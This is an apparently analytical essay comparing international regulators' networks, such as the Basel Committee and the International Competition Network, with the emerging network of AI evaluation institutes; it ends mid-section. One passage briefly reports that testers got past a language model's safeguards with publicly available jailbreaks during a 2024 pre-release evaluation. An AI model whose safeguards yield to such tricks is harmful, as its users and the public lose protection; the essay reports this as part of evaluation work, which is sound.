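# International Networks of National Regulators as Precedents for Cooperation among AI Institutes

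## What regulators' networks and AI institutes are

International networks of national regulators are standing arrangements through which agencies that oversee the same industry in different countries work together directly. Bank supervisors formed one in 1974, and regulators of securities, medicines, medical devices, competition and nuclear power have since formed others. Officials use these networks, mostly without treaties, to write common standards, examine one another's practice, exchange information and sometimes assess the same product side by side.

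In 2023 governments began to set up artificial intelligence (AI) institutes, which test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union formed their own network in November 2024. The regulators' networks are an obvious source of ideas for how these institutes might work together, but an important difference is that most of the institutes do not regulate anyone.

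### Regulators' networks

A regulators' network (political scientists say "transgovernmental network") is a standing arrangement in which national agencies deal directly with their foreign counterparts, usually without a treaty. The regulators negotiate for themselves rather than through diplomats, and parliaments do not ratify what they agree. They mostly produce soft law, meaning written commitments that members intend to follow but that do not legally bind any state. When the Basel Committee, the bank supervisors' network, raises the amount of capital it wants large banks to hold, banks do not have to comply until their own countries change their rules. Agencies work this way for several reasons, including speed, and scholars disagree about which matters most.

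The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is organized differently from regulators' networks. States join it by accepting its Statute, a treaty that took effect in 1957, and it has its own budget, a large permanent staff and inspectors who enter nuclear sites under binding safeguards agreements. No regulators' network has such inspectors or any comparable authority over a member. Nuclear regulators take part in the IAEA's work as representatives of their states, and they also meet among themselves in much smaller groups.

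The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is not based on a treaty either, but it is a private association of national standards bodies, one for each country, some public and some private. Committees of experts, many of whom work for industry, draft its standards, and firms may ignore them unless a government or customer requires them. In a regulators' network, the officials who agree on a text also apply it to the firms they supervise, so their agreement has more force than a standards committee's.

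Industry self-regulation can be much more coercive than either. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body, writes rules for stockbroking firms in the United States, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

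This arrangement differs from the looser sense of "self-policing" now used in AI. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord. Two months later, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 and aim to have board committees review compliance by the end of January 2027. The accord is private, like FINRA, but no law requires developers to sign it, and nobody can expel them from the market for leaving.

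The table lists the ten networks that serve as precedents. Membership figures are approximate where they change from year to year. A secretariat is the permanent staff that runs an international body between meetings.

| Network | Began | Members | Legal form | Secretariat | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | 1974 | 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Committee whose decisions have no legal force | At the Bank for International Settlements, Basel | Minimum standards for bank capital and liquidity |
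| International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) | 1983 | Securities regulators of about 130 jurisdictions, plus associates | Non-profit association | Madrid | Principles of securities regulation; an agreement on sharing information for enforcement |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | 2009 | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators of 24 jurisdictions and the EU, plus international bodies | Association under Swiss law | At the Bank for International Settlements, Basel | Recommendations on financial stability; peer reviews |
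| International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) | 1990 | More than 20 medicines regulators and drug-industry associations | Association under Swiss law since 2015 | Geneva | Technical guidelines for testing and registering medicines |
| International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) | 2011 | About a dozen device regulators | Voluntary forum | Moves with the chair | Guidance on regulating medical devices |
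| Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) | 1995 | More than 50 inspectorates | Non-binding arrangement between authorities | Geneva | Common guide to good manufacturing practice; training for inspectors |
| International Competition Network (ICN) | 2001 | About 140 competition agencies | Informal network | None permanent | Recommended practices, for example on merger review |
| Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) | 2006 | About 15 nuclear regulators at its height | Programme under agreed terms of reference | Staff of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency | Common positions on particular reactor designs |
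| Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) | 1999 | Heads of nearly 20 European nuclear regulators | Informal association | None permanent | Agreed safety levels for reactors |
| International Nuclear Regulators' Association (INRA) | 1997 | Heads of nine nuclear regulators | Informal association | None permanent | Regular meetings of the agency heads |

Informal networks vary in their legal form. IOSCO, the FSB and ICH have incorporated as associations, which lets them employ people and sign contracts but does not oblige any government to adopt what they write. Others have only terms of reference and a meeting calendar. Some networks also fit the type only partly. The FSB includes finance ministries as well as regulators, ICH has drug industry members, and MDEP relied on the staff of a treaty organisation, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).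 PIC/S replaced a 1970 treaty that could no longer admit new countries because it conflicted with European law.

The table has no column for the legal powers that members held at home before they joined, though this may matter more for a comparison with AI than any column it has. The regulators in these networks could already license a reactor, refuse a medicine or take a firm to court, so the networks only had to coordinate the use of those powers.

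### What an AI institute does

An AI institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. It may be called a safety institute, a security institute or a centre for standards. Governments have put these bodies in different places, and the Centre for Future Generations compared the first of them in 2024 in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Britain had built a new institute inside its science and technology ministry, starting from a 2023 taskforce. The United States and Japan were also building new institutes, though more slowly. The United States was building its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, and Japan was building its own under an agency that promotes information technology. The EU and Singapore had given the job to existing bodies. France's evaluation centre brought together a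 computer-science research institute and a metrology laboratory. Most of the institutes are closer to a body of measurement scientists than to a bank supervisor.

The AI institutes' most distinctive work is pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. The most important models to test are frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. In an early test in autumn 2024, the American and British institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the US company Anthropic. Anthropic gave them access for a limited period under voluntary agreements.

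The testers wanted to find out whether the model could assist with biological research open to misuse, whether it could carry out cyberattacks, how well it could do the work of software and AI engineers, and whether its safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests) held. They set it tasks in each area, sometimes giving it software tools, and compared its results with those of earlier models, because it is hard to tell from a score alone whether a new model has changed the risk.

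On a set of 40 public hacking exercises, the model solved about a third, roughly the same as the best of the models in the comparison. In most cases, the American testers got past its safeguards with "jailbreaks", tricks of wording that anyone could find online. The institutes published their findings that November, when the model was already on sale. They did not approve the release and had no power to refuse it, so their review was advisory, unlike a medicines regulator's decision on whether to approve a drug.

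Testing practice has since become more settled. In February 2026, the UK's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), set out the common ground among institutes in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it, report enough of their method for others to repeat it, and check the quality of their results, for instance by reading the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. When the purpose is to learn the most a model can do, they should also improve the instructions and adjust the settings to draw out its abilities. Evaluators call this elicitation, and doing it poorly can make a dangerous model look harmless.

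Institutes also test models after release, and they need nobody's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American institute's current web page, includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Before a closed model is released, its developer decides who can access it, unless the law provides otherwise.

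The EU's AI Office does have regulatory powers, and in 2024 the Centre for Future Generations described it as the only member of the group that did. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and impose fines. The same analysis considered these powers a mixed blessing, because a body that enforces the law may find it harder to win the trust of the companies it wants to study. That concern has some merit, but every regulator in the table faces the same problem and has learned to work with it.

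The British and American institutes both rely on developers' consent. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations, anecdotally, that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, whereas banks do not choose their supervisors on merit. The American institute has expanded its access by agreement, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists new arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing models before and after release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 then directed agencies to draw up a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as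 stopping short of licensing or preclearance. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November 2026, would oblige developers to submit covered models for review before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would allow 30 days for the evaluation, with a possible 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the reviewers' recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would give the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, access to the models, and the Commerce Department would write the regulations. It is still in committee. If it passed, the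 American government would gain the power to compel reviews, but the American member of the AI institutes' network might still lack it.

### The AI institutes' network

The institutes' network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement of intent from a summit in Seoul that May. The founding text of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) is a mission statement of about a page. It lists four areas of work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems, common practice in testing (including joint exercises), shared approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The verbs are "intend", "plan" and "hope", and each area is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The text creates no secretariat, budget, voting rule or complaints procedure. This is a light arrangement compared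 with the others in the table, though the competition agencies have run a far larger network with no permanent staff.

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France is a member alongside the EU, whose law applies to it. China is not a member. Neither is India, although members planned to meet at its AI Impact Summit in early 2026. AISI listed the same ten members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul.

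In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a sharper focus on the science of measurement. The new name drops the word "safety", but this isn't necessarily a retreat, since joint testing and common practice were in the mission statement from the start. The new name also suits the members better, because those who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to measure it.

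The Seoul meeting coincided with the network's first document of the kind listed in the last column of the table, a guide to best practice for third-party evaluators (outside bodies that test other people's models). It covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks, the settings that make two evaluations comparable, elicitation, and log-keeping. The guide is addressed to testers and contains no recommendations for developers. The members plan to cover agents next, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

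The American member has changed its name twice. In 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop, in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, described as a pivot away from "safety". In its announcement, which ASME quoted in *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". In late September 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order defined the new term, for the time being, as the same technologies that the law already covered. By November the centre had become the Center for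 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST has assigned the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to make voluntary agreements with developers. NIST also expects it to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Financial regulators also defend their home industries in international meetings, though this is usually not one of their stated duties.

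The centre is also weak at present. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, that it had no permanent director, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the agency anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. The network's best-funded national institute and its most important developers are in different countries. For a time in 2026, Washington asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute, but it has since dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

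LBC reported in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use his country's presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies, to work towards a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. G20 leaders set a partial precedent when they created the FSB at their 2009 meeting in London. But the FSB was set up to coordinate national regulators with legal powers, and only one of the ten members of the AI institutes' network is such a regulator. Which of the regulators' ways of cooperating could AI institutes copy, and under what conditions?

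## Why regulators cooperate without treaties, and what limits them

Scholars of international law have argued since the 1990s about why regulators' networks work when they do, which matters for judging what AI institutes could copy. Some believe that networks can supply much of the cooperation that regulation needs without any new authority above the state. Others think that networks succeed only where the members' interests already align. They disagree about why an agency would keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

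### The growth of networks

Networks have multiplied while treaty-making has slowed. Kenneth Abbott and Benjamin Faude report in *Low-Cost Institutions* (E-International Relations) that transgovernmental networks rose from 25 to 141 "over the past three decades", an increase of about four a year. They don't give the first and last years, but their figures come from a study published in 2018, so the period probably runs from the late 1980s to the mid-2010s. Governments deposited about 35 new multilateral treaties with the United Nations in each decade from 1950 to 2000, 20 in the following decade, and none between 2011 and 2013.

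The OECD's 2018 study, *The contribution of trans-governmental networks of regulators to international regulatory co-operation*, gathered information on 144 networks. The OECD has warned that an exhaustive list would be hard to draw up, so there may be more. The number of networks is also weak evidence of how well they work, because they are easy to set up. *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance* explains that informal bodies are easier than treaty bodies to create, run, change and leave. An agency that joins one risks little, but it may also commit itself to little.

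### The case for networks

The best-known argument for networks comes from *The Real New World Order* (1997), an essay by Anne-Marie Slaughter, then a professor of international law at Harvard. She started from the claim that a state is not a single actor. Its courts, regulators and legislators each deal with their counterparts abroad, mostly without direction from foreign ministries. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had described such dealings in the 1970s, but Slaughter thought they were fast becoming the most widespread and effective way of governing across borders.

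She then argued that globalisation takes power away from national regulators. Money, pollution and fraudsters cross borders easily, but an agency's authority usually stops at its own country's border. To enforce its own law, the agency needs help from foreign agencies, such as evidence about a suspect or a similar rule that keeps people from avoiding the law by moving abroad.

Agencies usually arrange to help each other through a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that legislatures neither negotiate nor ratify. This saves time, and the people who draft the agreement know the subject and will have to apply it. Slaughter's main example was the Basel Committee, which central bank governors created by a simple agreement and which in 1988 agreed on capital requirements for banks.

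Slaughter argued that such agreements are self-enforcing, because each country can enforce its own law better if the others also carry out the agreement. Governments therefore gain regulatory reach without handing power to an international body. *A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004) presented this as the solution to what Slaughter called the globalisation paradox: people need more government at the global level but do not want it centralised.

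The argument depends mainly on the claim that the pledges enforce themselves. Self-enforcement requires that a country gain by complying itself, which does not follow from the fact that it may well gain when other countries comply.

Other supporters of networks made smaller claims. Kal Raustiala, another international lawyer, argued in a 2002 article that networks supplement treaties rather than replace them. Officials who know one another's rules can make a treaty easier to reach, cooperate without one while governments are deadlocked, and help weaker agencies carry one out. Abbott and Faude give the Australia Group as an example of this layering. It is an informal body in which national experts work on technical matters in support of the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

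Agencies also have reasons of their own to join. Abbott and Faude cite research on IOSCO, the securities regulators' organisation, which found that membership helps independent regulators keep domestic politicians at a distance and build their reputations. This explains some of the growth in networks, but it does not show that the public benefits from it.

### Verdier's objection

Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, accepted that networks had filled a gap. For example, attempts to create a global competition regime had failed repeatedly since 1947, and competition agencies had built an informal network instead. But he thought Slaughter had mistaken success on easy problems for a general ability to govern.

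He summarized the reasoning on the law blog Opinio Juris. Regulators answer to legislatures, courts and interest groups at home, so they cannot simply pursue the best policy for the world. When a proposed standard would cost some countries more than others, the regulators divide along national lines. Diplomats can sometimes settle such a dispute by offering a concession on another subject, but a banking supervisor has no authority to trade a banking rule for lower tariffs, for example. The members either weaken the standard or adopt the one that the most powerful countries prefer. Later, when local firms complain, a regulator may apply the standard loosely, and the network cannot monitor or punish it.

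Verdier examined the Basel Committee, IOSCO and the International Competition Network, and found that members cooperated well where their interests converged but badly where they diverged. Regulators in developed markets pursued securities fraud together, and competition agencies reduced delays in reviewing international mergers. The 1988 Basel accord raised bank capital at first, but banks gradually won looser treatment from their national regulators. Offshore financial centres, which attract business partly through light regulation, had good reason to resist cooperation on enforcement, and powerful countries used coercion through other bodies.

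### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, can make the objection more precise. Suppose two agencies must each choose a format for their test reports, X or Y. Each can easily use the other's reports only if the formats match. Each cell in the table shows the benefit to Agency A, followed by the benefit to Agency B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

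| | Agency B uses format X | Agency B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency A uses format X** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Agency A uses format Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the agencies have promised each other to use X. If Agency A uses Y instead, its benefit falls from 3 to 1. Agency B faces the same loss, so both keep the promise without any court or inspector. The promise is still useful because both formats are equally good, and without some contact the agencies could easily have picked different ones. A network lets each agency know what to expect from the other.

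Now suppose the same agencies must choose between strict and lax rules for an industry. Strict rules in both countries protect everyone, but if one country's rules are laxer, firms will move there, bringing jobs and investment.

| | Agency B is strict | Agency B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agency A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Agency B is strict, Agency A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If Agency B is lax, Agency A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by being lax. Agency A does better by being lax either way, and the same holds for Agency B. Both end up lax with 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of individually sensible choices leaving everyone worse off.

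An informal promise to be strict does not change any number in the table, so each agency still has a reason to break it. A penalty would change the numbers. If an agency lost 2 for breaking its word, being lax with a strict partner would bring it 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for staying strict. But the penalty also has to be likely. If the partner discovers only half of all breaches, the expected loss is 1, which exactly cancels the gain from cheating. If it discovers fewer, the agency gains by cheating. Enforcement therefore depends on monitoring, and Verdier thought networks lacked both.

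Repeated dealings can sometimes replace a formal penalty. If Agency A turns lax and Agency B responds by becoming lax for good, Agency A gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, when it gets 2 instead of 3. Cheating is worthwhile only if Agency A values each year at less than half the year before. Regulators who expect to meet for decades have some protection against cheating, provided they can see what their partners are doing. But a supervisor who accepts a lenient reading of the rules may go unnoticed for years.

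### Conflict that a network can survive

Most real disputes lie somewhere between these two tables. Robert Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, argued that Verdier and Chris Brummer, another critic of networks, had been too quick to dismiss every case in which members disagree. Suppose Agency A already uses format X, Agency B uses format Y, and switching is inconvenient. If both use X, Agency A gets 4 and Agency B gets 2. If both use Y, Agency A gets 2 and Agency B gets 4. If they use different formats, each gets 1. Each agency will press for its own format, and each may hold out, hoping the other gives way. But once they settle on X, Agency B gets 2 by staying and only 1 by leaving, so it stays.

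Ahdieh drew on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied Cold War bargaining. Schelling observed that even armies at war can stop at a river because each expects the other to make its stand there. The armies want opposite things, but they still need a shared expectation about where the fighting will stop. A network can create such an expectation, for instance by circulating a draft standard that each regulator assumes the others will adopt.

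Ahdieh is right that such an agreement will last once members make it, but Verdier's worry about reaching it remains. The numbers don't determine whether X or Y will win, and an agency with a larger market behind it can usually wait longer. Countries with less weight, or with no part in the negotiations, may end up switching to someone else's format.

Trust can matter as well. In the earlier choice between strict and lax rules, if firms valued the approval of a strict regulator, an agency that turned lax alone might get 2 instead of 4. Each agency would then do best by matching the other. Both would like to be strict together, but neither would want to be strict alone. A network can help a great deal here by letting members see one another's practice. Brummer accepted that networks help in these cases but thought that financial regulators seldom face them, because they differ in philosophy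 and in how hard it is for them to adjust, and because they compete for business.

Much of the argument about networks is therefore a factual dispute about how much a country gains by being lax while others are strict. The gain varies by industry, and in finance it has often been large.

### Zaring's reply and the record

David Zaring, a legal scholar who had written in favour of networks, replied to Verdier in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, published on Opinio Juris. He first asked what Verdier was comparing networks with. Countries sometimes ignore treaties too, and Zaring described several of the grandest legal institutions, though not the World Trade Organization, as ossified and often inactive. A network that sometimes fails may still do better than these alternatives.

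He also defended coordination as an achievement. Both sides of a contract expect to benefit, and nobody calls the contract a failure for that reason. Specialist firms make contracts even though they can't trade a loss in one line of business for a win in another. Specialist regulators may even notice chances to coordinate that diplomats at a summit would miss.

Zaring conceded, however, that networks do not work "when we would most like them to work". During the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Basel Committee was nearly silent, IOSCO promised to study the matter, and the G20 governments led the international response. Zaring still gave networks qualified support. The crisis also hurt their reputation among scholars. By Ahdieh's count, mentions of such networks in law journals peaked in 2010 and then steadily declined.

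Zaring's comparison is a good argument against abandoning networks, but it doesn't support Slaughter's claim about self-enforcement. Verdier's later survey, *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (2013), fits both views fairly well. Verdier identified five aims that countries could not achieve alone. Cooperation had largely succeeded at two: helping regulators supervise and enforce across borders (IOSCO's memorandum on sharing information is a leading example) and removing obstacles to international finance by harmonising some requirements. Cooperation had done poorly at the other three: raising standards where domestic opposition was strong, keeping safety requirements high over time, and stopping countries from harming one another, as when each grabs the local assets of a failing international bank.

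Regulators keep using networks despite their uneven results. Verdier gave a more historical explanation for this than defenders of networks, who usually say that governments weighed the drawbacks and chose the best tool. The planners of the post-war monetary system expected governments to restrict capital flows, so they created no organisation to regulate private international finance. When that system collapsed in the 1970s, regulators had urgent problems and no authority to sign treaties, so they improvised. Since then, regulators have wanted to protect their independence, financial firms have resisted costly rules, and the great powers have preferred loose arrangements that they can dominate. Verdier found that initiatives usually succeeded when at least one of these groups strongly supported them and the others did not object.

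### Who holds the officials to account?

Another objection, which applies even to networks that work well, is that they weaken democratic accountability. Bank supervisors can agree on a rule abroad without any parliament voting on it, then cite the agreement at home as a reason to change domestic regulation. Slaughter noted that regulators often cited Basel Committee agreements this way. Legislators who dislike the rule are told that the country must keep in step with others, and voters cannot easily tell who made the decision.

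In *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy*, Slaughter (2003) took the problem more seriously than she had in 1997, citing Sol Picciotto's argument that moving decisions into specialist bodies makes political questions look like technical ones. She also separated networks by the source of their authority. Some operate inside an international organisation, some operate under an agreement between heads of government, and some, like the Basel Committee, arose without either. She discussed this last group under the heading "Agencies on the Loose?" The AI institutes' network started with somewhat more political backing, since it followed a statement of intent that governments made at the Seoul summit.

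In 1997 Slaughter expected national legislators to watch these networks more closely and to form their own. In 2003 she also proposed global information agencies, modelled on European Union bodies that gather and publish information. Other lawyers want networks to follow the procedures that many domestic agencies must follow. They call this approach global administrative law, after a symposium that *Mapping a Hidden World of International Regulatory Cooperation* describes as highly influential.

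The procedures consist of notice, consultation and published reasons. The network publishes a draft before it adopts anything, then invites comments and leaves enough time to consider them. When it decides, it explains its decision and how it dealt with the main objections. Together these steps give a legislator, firm or campaign group a chance to intervene while the text can still change. The Basel Committee now publishes its major proposals for comment.

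These remedies work better against secrecy than against the lack of consent, because a parliament that can send comments still has no vote. They also take time, although speed was supposed to be one of the advantages of networks. The organisations most able to write detailed comments are often the regulated firms.

Verdier deliberately left accountability out of his argument, but the two objections are in tension. People who worry about accountability think officials in networks are too free from domestic politics, while Verdier thought they were too closely tied to it to strike a good bargain. Both can be true of the same agency on different subjects, since politicians and firms give little attention to a reporting format and a great deal to a rule that costs money. Stronger parliamentary control would make a network more legitimate, but it would also make agreement harder on contested subjects.

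### The argument that AI changes too fast for anything else

The case for networks has returned in AI policy. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, February 2025) argued that only networked and distributed governance can respond to the pace of AI. The paper was a response to calls from the UN Secretary-General, the leaders of OpenAI and others for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry, Meltzer and their two co-authors work with the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. Both institutions receive money from large AI developers and say that donors do not influence their findings.

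They argue that no single government or organisation knows enough to keep up with AI, because developers do not fully understand their models and a model's abilities can change after release when other people train it further. They would therefore rather have many bodies working in parallel, so that others carry on if one stalls and the overlap between them creates natural experiments. They include the AI safety institutes among these bodies, but also the G7, the OECD, standards organisations, companies and academics, a much broader group than a network of regulators. As evidence that this approach can move quickly, they cite the burst of agreements that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, including the G7's code of conduct, the White House's voluntary commitments from developers and the Bletchley Declaration.

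Speed helps members reach an agreement but gives them no reason to keep it, and all three examples are voluntary. The internet is also proposed as a model because it runs on shared protocols without a central governing body. But following internet protocols is like using a common report format. A computer that ignores the protocols cannot communicate with the others, so its owner has a reason to follow them. By contrast, a government that permits a riskier model than its neighbours do may attract investment or gain a military advantage.

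The paper itself provides some of the evidence for this worry. It warns that divergent regulation could lead to a race to the bottom, and it describes AI as central to the rivalry between the United States and China, whose cooperation on AI has been "tentative and narrow". Having several forums protects against the failure of any one of them, but a country can still make promises in all of them and break them.

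Abbott and Faude, who are broadly sympathetic to informal bodies, consider them a poor choice when members disagree about who should bear the burdens, when members can gain by breaking the agreement, or when breaches are hard to detect. Agreements on common testing methods mostly avoid these problems. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model could have all three. Breaches could be hard to detect because developers train their models in private and, outside the EU, mostly decide whether an institute may examine a closed model.

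None of this makes a treaty likely or quick, and a weak network may still be better than a treaty that nobody signs. Abbott and Faude suggest that informal cooperation can survive even between hostile governments, because officials work on technical matters that attract little attention. Bank supervisors had that advantage for years, but AI institutes probably lack it, since senior politicians now follow their work closely enough that in 2026 the US government temporarily asked American companies to keep new models from the British institute.

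## Running a network without a secretariat: the competition agencies

Competition agencies prosecute price-fixing, review mergers and act against dominant firms that shut out rivals. Since 2001 they have worked together through the International Competition Network (ICN), which has no headquarters and no employees. Its members do the work of a secretariat, using staff paid by their own governments. The arrangement is cheap and has lasted 25 years, but the network has struggled to follow up on its recommendations.

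### How the network began

Konrad von Finckenstein (2021), the network's first chair, recalled that attempts to add competition rules to the World Trade Organization had failed. Progress at the OECD was "painfully slow" because governments had to reach consensus. In February 2000 an American advisory committee proposed a new venue where officials, companies and other organisations could discuss competition problems. A year later the International Bar Association brought more than 40 senior officials and practitioners to Ditchley Park in England to discuss whether this was feasible.

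According to ICN's own history, agencies from 14 jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union and Zambia, launched the network in New York on 25 October 2001. There were 15 founding agencies because the United States has two, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The founders agreed on a four-page *Memorandum on the Establishment and Operation of the International Competition Network*. They saw no need for a permanent secretariat "for the time being", because groups of members would run each project. The chair would keep the list of contacts, the host country would pay for each conference, and everyone else would cover their own costs.

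### How members share the work

Members still follow most of that plan. Under ICN's current rules, the *Operational Framework* (2025), a steering group of about 21 agencies chooses the projects and approves the results. It decides by consensus, meaning that almost all of its members support a proposal or abstain. An agency that disagrees can record its dissent but cannot block the decision alone. The steering group's membership comes up for renewal every year.

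Five working groups do most of the network's work. They cover cartels, mergers, the conduct of dominant firms, how to run an effective agency, and advocacy (persuading governments and the public of the value of competition). Up to four agencies chair each group for staggered three-year terms, so some experienced chairs remain when others leave. The groups work mainly by email, calls and webinars, and sometimes repeat a webinar for members in Asian time zones. They also hold workshops, and the whole network meets once a year, most recently in Manila in May 2026.

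Private lawyers, economists, academics, and business and consumer representatives take part in the network as "non-governmental advisers". They join by invitation, pay their own expenses and comment on drafts, but have no say in how the members run it.

A recent revision of the network's manual for cartel investigators shows how the network drafts and approves a text. Britain's competition authority led a rewrite of the chapter on raids, with help from agencies in Brazil, Canada, Spain, Mexico and South Korea. They consulted the cartel group twice and the outside advisers once, and the steering group approved the chapter in March 2025.

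Member agencies staff what the network calls its secretariat for renewable two-year terms. Italy's competition authority leads it, with support from agencies in Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They maintain the website and records, organise the selection of chairs, and ask members for voluntary contributions. The network uses some of its money to help eligible agencies travel to meetings.

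### From recommended practice to national law

A merger between two multinational companies can require approval in dozens of countries, each with its own forms, deadlines and rules about which deals to report. Merger notification was one of the network's first subjects, and officials and private lawyers drafted recommended practices on it together. Each practice is a short statement followed by comments.

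One practice calls for clear reporting thresholds based on quantities that a firm can measure objectively. Annual sales meet this standard, but market share may not, because a firm and an agency may disagree about which products belong to the market.

Another recommended practice deals with a deal's local connection. Suppose a carmaker with large sales in one country buys a foreign factory that sells nothing there. If the country's law counts only the buyer's sales, the carmaker must report a deal that is unlikely to affect local competition. Under the recommended practice, the duty to report depends on the local activities of at least two of the parties, or of the business being bought.

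The members first adopted three practices, then four more, and the list eventually grew to 13 subjects. They adopted these practices even though many of their own merger laws did not conform to them (CPI Antitrust Chronicle, 2011), which was easier because compliance was voluntary.

An agency that wants to use the practices starts by comparing them with its own law. ICN published a tip sheet to help with this, and officials who are unsure whether a rule conforms can ask the group responsible. The agency can then change its own policies, but it needs the legislature to amend the law. Competition Policy International's *The International Competition Network Merger Working Group* gives this as one reason no single method of implementation suits every country.

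Early counts of members that made or proposed changes are encouraging for a nonbinding text. *Implementation of the Recommended Practices for Merger Notification and Review Procedures* (Coppola, 2005) reports on interviews with 27 jurisdictions that had made or proposed changes to bring their laws closer to the practices. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, put the share at 46% of members with merger laws shortly after the practices were adopted. Both counts combine completed and proposed changes, and they include countries that moved a little closer to the practices without fully conforming. Surveys of agencies and law firms in 2003 and 2004 found very mixed compliance.

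In February 2016 the network began a broader survey, asking all members with merger laws to assess their own systems against each practice and to explain how the ICN had influenced any reforms. ICN's *MWG N&P Recommended Practices Member Self-Assessment* (2017) reports that 80 of 100 jurisdictions had taken part by April. Coverage was good, but the results rely on the agencies' assessments of themselves.

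It is also hard to tell how many of the changes happened because of the ICN. A government already rewriting its merger law may use the practices as a convenient template. *Conformity with International Recommendations on Merger Reviews* (Evenett and Hijzen, 2006) used public survey data to study what explained conformity with four of the practices. Economic and political factors seemed to matter more than legal and institutional ones, and the pattern differed markedly between the network's founders and later members. The practices probably guided many reforms, but there is less evidence that they caused countries to reform.

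### What the network leaves to its members

The ICN makes no rules and settles no disputes. In July 2001, a few months before the network began, the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, which the US Justice Department had been willing to allow with conditions. If the two agencies disagreed about a merger in this way today, neither they nor the companies could ask the ICN to decide who was right. Its members can agree on how to analyse mergers and still reach opposite conclusions about a particular one.

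The network has agreed on frameworks that help agencies cooperate on cartel and merger cases, but its cartel framework covers only non-confidential information. Agencies that want to exchange confidential evidence need another legal basis.

### Membership and the American role

The network grew from 15 agencies to 59 by its first conference in 2002, and ICN (2022) counted 141. Some countries have more than one agency, so the number of countries is lower.

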